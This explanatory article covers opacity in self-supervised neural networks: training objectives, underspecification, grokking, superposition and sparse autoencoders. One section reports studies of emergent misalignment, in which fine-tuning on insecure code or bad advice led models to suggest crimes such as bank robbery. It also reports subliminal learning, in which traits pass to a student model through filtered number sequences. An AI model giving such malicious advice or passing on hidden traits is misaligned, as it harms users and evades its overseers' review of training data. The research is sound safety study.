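# The black-box problem in self-supervised deep learning, and the risks of opaque models in high-impact uses

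## What self-supervised models are and what "black box" means

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on raw data, such as text or images, that people have not labeled. The training program hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and adjusts the network until it predicts the hidden part well. Most large AI models now in use, including the language models behind chatbots, were first trained this way. The black-box problem is that engineers can read every number inside such a model and repeat any calculation it performs, yet often cannot say what it has learned or why it gave a particular answer. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists do not fully understand why a system produces a certain output from a given input, or why some models do so well on data they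 were not trained on. These gaps become pressing when a model helps diagnose a patient or refuse a loan and the people responsible cannot give reasons for the result.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. As Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* explains, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

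a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations that encodes it.

A very small network makes this concrete. The function "exclusive or" equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single neuron with a simple on-off threshold can compute it, but two neurons feeding a third can. Let f turn negative numbers into zero and leave the rest alone, and set

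h₁ = f(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs 1 and 0, the activations h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0, so y is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, the activations are 2 and 1, so y is 0. Each part's role is easy to see because h₁ counts the ones, h₂ rises above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the last step then brings the output back to 0. A large language model does similar arithmetic with billions of weights, and a neuron's role is no longer obvious from its weights.

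Nobody sets billions of weights by hand. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the targets, and let an algorithm called gradient descent reduce it. The gradient, ∇L(w), records how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The update rule, as Vassar College (2025) teaches it, subtracts a scaled copy of the gradient from the weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

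Here η is the step size. For example, a network with one weight might compute w × x, with x = 2, a target of 6 and a starting weight of 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and reduces the error to 5.76. Further steps move the weight towards 3. In a deep network, a procedure called backpropagation finds the gradient for all the weights in a single pass, working backwards from the loss layer by layer.

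### Training without labels

In supervised learning, people provide the targets, such as the animal's name for each picture of an animal, while in self-supervised learning the targets are derived from the data itself. Much of the work in self-supervised learning uses three training objectives.

The objective behind chatbots is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, with a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The text itself continues with "all", so no annotator has to mark the right answer. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a sequence of T predictions:

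L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss at this position is 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53 and the correction to the weights would have been larger. Every position in the corpus supplies one such correction. Jurafsky and Martin mention Dolma, an open collection of English text that holds three trillion tokens.

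Masked prediction hides words in the middle of a text instead of at the end. The best-known model of this type is BERT, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe its task as guessing a missing word from the words on both sides. Stanford University's *Masked Language Models* gives the example "The … of Walden Pond … so beautifully blue", with "water" and "is" removed; BERT's training picks 15% of tokens at random for this treatment. The loss is again cross-entropy, now averaged over the m chosen tokens:

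L = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | the surrounding text)

If the model gave "water" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.9, the two terms would be 0.51 and 0.11, and the loss would be 0.31. Researchers train image models in a similar way by hiding patches of a picture and scoring the network on how well it reconstructs them.

Contrastive learning involves no gap to fill. The training program makes two altered views of one photograph, say a crop and a recoloured copy, and the network turns each into a representation. The loss falls when the two representations are alike and when both differ from those of other photographs. Write z for one view, z⁺ for its partner, and s for a similarity score between −1 and 1. A common form is

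L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and the other pictures in the comparison, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner scores 0.9, and two unrelated photographs score 0.1 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the partner scored only 0.3, the loss would be 0.91. The unrelated photographs are essential in this version because without them the network could reach a perfect score by giving every picture the same representation.

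OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP applies the same idea to images and text. It learns to represent a picture as close to its own caption and far from the captions of other pictures. Some researchers class CLIP and other self-supervised models as "unsupervised learning", since nobody labelled the data for the purpose. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes unsupervised learning as a search for patterns without feedback on which ones are useful or correct. That description fits self-supervised models only loosely, because they get feedback at every step from the hidden word or the matching caption, but none about which concepts to form.

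### From pretraining to a downstream task

Engineers call this first, broad stage of training pretraining, and they call the resulting network a pretrained model or foundation model. A specific use built on top of it, such as detecting a disease or sorting complaints, is a downstream task. Several methods can adapt a pretrained model to a downstream task, and they differ in how much of the original network they change.

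Fine-tuning continues training on new data, such as legal or medical text, and changes some or all of the weights. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. A lighter method leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its representations. A hospital could do this with a modest set of labelled X-rays. The labels would shape the classifier, but the representations would still come entirely from pretraining.

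Prompting a model does not change its weights. A user can classify a sentence as positive or negative by giving the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Worked examples in the prompt often improve the results. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can help, apparently because they convey the task and the format more than the content. A user can therefore put a model to a new use in a minute, without training it further or learning more about how it works.

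### The senses of "black box"

People call a system a black box for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A company may keep its model secret, in which case disclosure would help. The person affected may lack the training to read code, in which case an expert could help. In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished both from a harder case, in which experts have full access to a system and still do not understand it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* addresses only this third case and quotes Burrell's explanation that it comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason.

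Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is shallow when a bank refuses a customer a credit card and says only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. When the bank's own analysts don't know the reasons either, Müller calls it standard or black-box opacity. Opacity is deep when no expert could ever find out the reasons, whatever the effort. A claim of deep opacity is much stronger than the other two because it rules out help from future research, and present ignorance alone cannot establish it.

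Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Under this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time, which seems right, since a network can be less opaque to its developers than to a patient, and less opaque next year than today. But because the definition requires knowing all the relevant elements, almost any large program would be opaque to almost everyone. Much depends on which elements count as relevant. Durán and Formanek offered a narrower version in 2018, under which a process is opaque unless the person can access and survey the steps of the justification.

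Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a computational process would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Creel objects that checking a long enough program this way would take longer than a human life. For example, a language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, and a person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years. Creel's more fundamental objection is that the checker might finish and still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

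Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used. A program can have one without the others. Cosmologists had two standard software packages for the same calculations and understood the theory behind both, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal.

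Neural networks mainly lack functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm they have learned. Creel points out that someone with the weights and an image could in principle trace every neuron's response, arrive at the network's answer, and still not know why the classification succeeded. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) distinguishes the training procedure from the trained model. The procedure is transparent, and students in a first course often write backpropagation themselves. The trained model is opaque because, although its weights can be inspected, nobody can survey them and say what rules they implement. Duede and Davey infer that such a model also lacks structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Creel disagrees, at least about small networks, and holds that one can know how the network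 runs as code without knowing what algorithm it has learned. The disagreement is partly over what "the algorithm" means. If it means the arithmetic, engineers know exactly how the code carries it out. If it means the learned rule, they cannot know how the code realises it, because they have not identified the rule.

The claim that training is transparent also needs qualifying. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what real-world patterns a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how its weights evolved during training. Engineers know the update rule and can record every step, but they still struggle to explain some of the results. One example is grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training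 data. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to the dynamics of training itself. They write about supervised learning, but the distinction also applies to self-supervised training, which likewise lowers a loss by gradient descent and differs mainly in where the targets come from. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, also recognises two kinds of opacity and argues that each stems from only one of five common properties of deep networks. If that is correct, most of those properties do not cause opacity.

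### What it would mean to understand a model

If opacity is a lack of understanding, its meaning depends on what counts as understanding, which is not settled. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, treats what interpretability is as a philosophical question that more engineering will not answer by itself. In practice, people tend to want to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, to explain one of its outputs, or to know the general rules it follows. A reader can do all three at a glance for the "exclusive or" network above, but for larger systems it can be possible to do one and not another.

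Two cases from mathematics show the difference between predicting a program's answers and knowing the rules it follows. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved by computer that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no human can survey the whole calculation. Even so, they knew the rules it followed and could in principle say what it was doing at any moment. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network trained for the same job that has never misjudged a case in testing. A mathematician could predict with some confidence that its next answer will be right, but would still have no idea how it reaches its answers.

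Explaining a single output is often enough for a doctor or a rejected applicant, but it does not amount to understanding the whole model. Creel gives the example of a program in which only one path is easy to trace, the one that immediately returns an error message. Following that path teaches very little about the rest of the program. Creel accepts that partial transparency can be enough for a particular purpose, and discusses LIME, a method that explains one diagnosis by fitting a simple formula to the network's answers for slightly altered versions of the same patient's data. The formula may give the doctor a usable reason, but an explanation is faithful only if it identifies the causes that actually produced the output. Because the formula is fitted to the network's answers and not to its internal workings, it can match those answers for data close to the patient's and still get the causes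 wrong.

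## Why the training objective does not determine what a model learns

Many different internal rules would let a network predict the same data equally well, so the training objective does not determine which one it learns. LIME's explanations have a similar ambiguity.

### One prediction, several possible rules

Suppose a model is training on the sentence "Mars has two moons" and has processed the first three words. Its vocabulary consists of "moons", "moon", "planet" and "star". An untrained model gives each word a probability of 0.25, so the loss at this position is 1.39. At least three kinds of change to the weights could raise the probability of "moons" to 0.85. The model could store the exact phrase, so that "Mars has two" leads to "moons". It could learn the grammatical rule that a plural noun follows "two", which favors "moons" because it is the only plural in the vocabulary. Or it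 could store the fact that two moons orbit Mars.

The loss falls to 0.16 in all three cases, because it depends only on the probability of the true next word. The gradient does not separate them either. A language model computes a score s(w) for every word w and converts the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is

∂L/∂s(w) = p(w) − y(w)

where y(w) is 1 for the true next word and 0 for the others. For "moons" this comes to −0.15 whichever rule produced the 0.85. Backpropagation then carries the correction back through whatever weights currently affect the score, so the result depends partly on what the network was already doing.

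On other text, the three rules make different predictions. After "She borrowed two", only the grammatical rule favours "books" over "book". After "The number of moons that orbit Mars is", only the stored fact favours "two". A large and varied corpus therefore narrows the options, since a grammatical rule lowers the loss at millions of positions and a stored phrase at very few. But training on a corpus cannot distinguish between rules that make the same predictions throughout it, and a large network can store all three rules at once.

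### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Engineers usually check a model by testing it on examples left out of training. But they normally pick these at random from the same collection as the training data, so rules that agree on the training data will mostly agree on the test data too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the data, architecture and training procedure together) underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on such a test.

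The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but not β or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.4 with D at 5 days, or 0.25 with D at 20 days. At the predicted peak, about 15% of the population is infectious at once with the first pair of values, and about 48% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

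For deep networks, the researchers retrained the same pipeline many times and changed only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates random choices such as the initial weights. They confirmed that the models had nearly equal test scores, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A classifier's ordinary score was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted pictures.

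Those classifiers learned from labels, but the team also tested self-supervised pretraining. They pretrained BERT five times on the same text with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. When the task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their reliance on gender stereotypes varied much more. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a sentence-similarity task. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which suggests that pretraining partly determined how much they relied on stereotypes.

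This study is now old, BERT had 340 million weights, and five pretraining runs are a small sample. But the argument does not depend on the models being small, and a larger image model showed the same pattern. The scores of 30 copies fine-tuned from a single pretrained checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures.

Some shortcuts improve a model's performance on its training data, as when one skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink marks. Retraining on the same data would tend to bring such a shortcut back. Underspecification is a different problem, because the same training pipeline may produce a sound model on one run and an unsound one on the next. Developers could then keep the sound model, but only if someone had devised a stress test that distinguishes the two.

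### Why training is hard to foresee

Stein and Raidl propose an explanation for why small choices in training have effects that even experts fail to anticipate. They treat training as a dynamical system in which the weights are the state, the update rule changes the state, and the data are the environment. They argue that such a system shares three properties with complex systems in nature.

Sensitivity to initial conditions is one reason the training objective does not determine what a model learns. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). If the starting value is 0.51, the tenth value is 0.53, but if the starting value is 0.52, the tenth is 0.996. The range from which engineers draw a neural network's random initial weights can have a comparable effect. In one image-classification experiment Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task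 with one range but not with another. In a different study, the choice of range changed the test error by up to 12%. Engineers have few principles for predicting which range will work, so they often guess and then adjust.

Feedback between weights also makes the outcome of training hard to predict. Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that the output is w₁w₂x, with x = 1 and a target of 6. The derivative of the squared error with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 6)w₂, so each step for w₁ depends on w₂, and each step for w₂ likewise depends on w₁. Very small steps from the starting point (1, 2) lead to roughly (2.2, 2.8), while from (1, 5) they lead to roughly (1.2, 5.0). This case is simple enough to solve on paper, but in a large network the next step of each weight may depend on billions of others. Researchers have no manageable formula for the whole path, so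 they run the training, observe what happens and generalise from a limited number of runs. Both end points in the example compute 6x, however, so different weights do not necessarily produce different behaviour.

The remaining property is sensitivity to the data, including their order. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which altering a single training image, too slightly for a person to see, flipped a classifier's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

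They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since removing any of these properties would change how networks learn. That may be true of the path training takes, but it does not imply that the finished model must stay opaque, because understanding a result does not always require understanding every step that led to it.

Although their analysis covers only supervised training, feedback works the same way in self-supervised training, and the BERT experiment shows directly that the pretraining seed matters. Sensitivity to data is harder to judge. One sentence among trillions of tokens probably has far less influence than one picture in a small collection, but no one can read trillions of tokens and work out their combined effect. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model, its initial weights encode what it learned in pretraining instead of being random, so the same fine-tuning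 data can affect two pretrained models differently.

### Bad advice and random numbers

Two experiments from 2025 show that fine-tuning can have effects far removed from the content of the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same domains had no such effect.

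This kind of fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-token loss. On a dataset that contains only questions about cars, "give bad advice about cars" and "give harmful advice about everything" lower that loss equally. Gradient descent seems to favour the broader rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. They then varied the learning schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice, but found no run that fitted the data as well and stayed clearly better aligned. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the result suggests that the starting weights and the optimiser can push nearly every run towards the same outcome even when the loss does not determine it.

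Later studies confirm the effect but show that it varies with the training data and the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models on questions outside their training domain, collecting 1,344 replies per model. It reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of replies after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a deception benchmark, but cites work that found no effect in the open model Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, including a model with 397 billion weights.

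Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Using the original model's activations before any harmful training, they measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training questions. Closer questions received more malicious answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions. They also found that putting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as code, weakened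 the effect by about half. On their account, the outcome is partly predictable, but predicting it requires the model's activations as well as the training text.

Further training on good examples also may not remove misalignment reliably. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, yet still gave many to two of them when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

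A careful reviewer might notice insecure code, but the data in the other 2025 experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, look like noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure. Researchers give one copy of a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it produce sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait, then train a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples without giving it the instruction. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), their filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and the student still acquired the trait.

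*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition for the transfer. This makes sense if the numbers have no hidden meaning but push a particular set of weights in a particular direction. According to the more exact account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the instruction acts on the teacher much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. To look for the signal in the data, experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. In small models, these substitutes preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the signal was therefore in slightly altered frequencies, which a person reading the sequences would be very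 unlikely to notice.

Researchers still dispute how widely this happens. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes that the original replications in open models worked for only some animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is correct, the danger may be smaller when developers fine-tune all the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also became more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. More encouragingly, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights alone.

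### A small network that researchers decoded

Researchers can sometimes discover how a trained network works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, kept the rest for testing, and then worked out the algorithm it had learned.

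The algorithm works like a clock, on which three hours after ten is one. The network first places the input numbers, a and b, on several circles, one for each frequency k. On each circle, a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113, and b is placed the same way. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It then combines the two points with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

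sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This turns the addition of numbers into the addition of angles, and going past 113 simply means going round the circle again. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With equal weights αₖ = 1 and inputs 110 and 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 5, while the neighbouring answer, 3, scores about −2. A single slow wave with k = 1 would score them 1 and 0.998, which are nearly impossible to tell apart. The five faster waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

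Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening in the network. A formula using a single frequency captured most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer. Replacing those neurons' activations with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. These results are much stronger evidence than a formula that only reproduces the network's answers, because the interventions tested the parts of the network that produce those answers.

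The training history also shows how little the loss on the training data determined what the network learned. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. The circular algorithm developed over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on the withheld pairs stayed poor. Performance on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only afterwards, as the memorised solution faded. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, ran a similar experiment and points out that a lookup table and a general rule give different answers only on withheld pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Their networks did not make the switch without weight decay or some similar pressure.

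The researchers needed prior knowledge to recognise the algorithm. They saw that activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased, and they applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. They could then describe the table that encodes the input numbers with six frequencies, and the products of sines and cosines inside the network matched known identities. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay in favour of funding mathematics, argues that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure. Someone without that training could have inspected every weight and found only wavy tables. The team also knew the correct answer for all 12,769 inputs. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and even this small network took a lot of manual work to decode.

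Decoding one network does not show how a similar network works. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that small changes to the settings or initial weights could produce a different algorithm. Instead of adding the angles, as the clock algorithm does, this "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the result falls in. Its scores contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so they become weak when the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. When the researchers isolated a single circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

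McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both procedures can be seen as versions of a single, more abstract one. Each frequency picks out a set of numbers that contains the answer, and the overlap between the sets identifies the answer. Whether these networks learned the same thing therefore depends on how abstractly one describes what they learned, and finding the common description took further mathematics, from group theory.

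## How concepts are stored inside a network, and whether neurons can be read

Nanda and colleagues could decode their addition network partly because most of its neurons had simple roles. If the same were true of larger models, researchers could start by labelling neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case as an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Many neurons in real networks did not fit this description. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early researchers studied closely, responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

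Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The things may have something in common that observers have missed, or the network may encode two properties as different mixtures of the same two neurons. Suppose "cat" adds 0.71 to both neuron A and neuron B, while "car" adds 0.71 to A and subtracts 0.71 from B. Neuron A responds equally to cats and cars, but A + B still measures only "cat" and A − B only "car", so no information is lost. A more troubling possibility, called superposition, is that the network has more properties to encode than it has neurons, so some properties have to share. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda, who led the addition study, writes that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but not the reverse.

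### Three features in two neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. The smallest useful case has three features and two neurons. Draw the two activations as a point in a plane, and give the features arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

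The dot product of two arrows, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, measures how much they overlap. It is 0 for arrows at right angles. For d₁ and d₂ it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same value. The network encodes an input by adding up the arrows, each scaled by the strength x of its feature. A later neuron can then read feature i by taking a dot product and applying ReLU, the function used in the "exclusive or" network, which turns negative numbers into zero:

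h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃,  x̂ᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · h)

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then h is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the readout is 0.5, 0.5, 0, so both appear at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the readout is the same as for an empty input.

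Sharing therefore reduces error only when features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in one input out of 100, independently of the others. If the network gives two features a neuron each and drops the third, its average squared error is 0.01. Sharing reduces this to about 0.00015. But if each feature were present half the time, sharing would give an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature.

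More arrows would fit in the plane, but they would be easier to confuse. In a set of five, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, which ReLU does not remove. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". It also describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a small network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

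Large networks have far more room than this. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles. If dot products of up to ε in size are tolerable, though, the number of directions grows exponentially with n. To see why, pick N directions at random. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2exp(−nε²/2), and there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below N²exp(−nε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of directions has no bad pairs at all. The space therefore holds at least about

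N = exp(nε²/4)

nearly orthogonal directions. With ε at 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, the formula gives 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000.

Interference limits how many features a network can use at once. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. If 100 features are active together, their overlaps add up to noise of about 0.3 on every readout. The network could therefore store an enormous number of features but have only a few active on each input.

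### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a network stores features in superposition, its neurons have no clean labels, but each feature still has a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one place inside it. For each record, an encoder computes a longer list of numbers, f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

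f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c),  ĥ = Vf + b

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used autoencoders with eight times as many entries in f as in h. In the classic version, training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises activity in f, so that few entries are above zero for any one input. Each entry is a candidate feature, and a column of V gives its direction. Researchers then name each entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or use another language model to do this.

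For the three arrows, a good encoder would have d₁, d₂ and d₃ as the rows of W. It would turn the activations (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), undoing the superposition. But suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. Listing both at full strength adds a penalty of 2λ, whereas an extra entry that points at their sum, (0.5, 0.87), adds only λ. Training can then favour an entry for the pair, even if the rest of the model always treats the two separately. Doing well on the autoencoder's objective therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the rule that matters, and the same is true of the model and its own training objective.

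Arora and colleagues list other drawbacks. The autoencoder's copy is imperfect, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. A concept may split across several narrow features, and a narrow feature may absorb cases that belong to a broader one. Even so, autoencoders have revealed features that individual neurons did not. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the image classifier and found curve detectors that filled gaps left by the known curve-detecting neurons. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

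### The case against neurons, reopened

Measurements from 2023 made individual neurons look almost impossible to interpret. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. An automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He also helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now argues that the field misread its evidence.

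The essay counts "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, instead of neurons. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which (the gate) first passes through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Models with up to trillions of weights gave similar results.

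These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the figures as a rough guide and doubts that a single score matters much. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also combines several changes, since the two projects studied different models with different tools and criteria.

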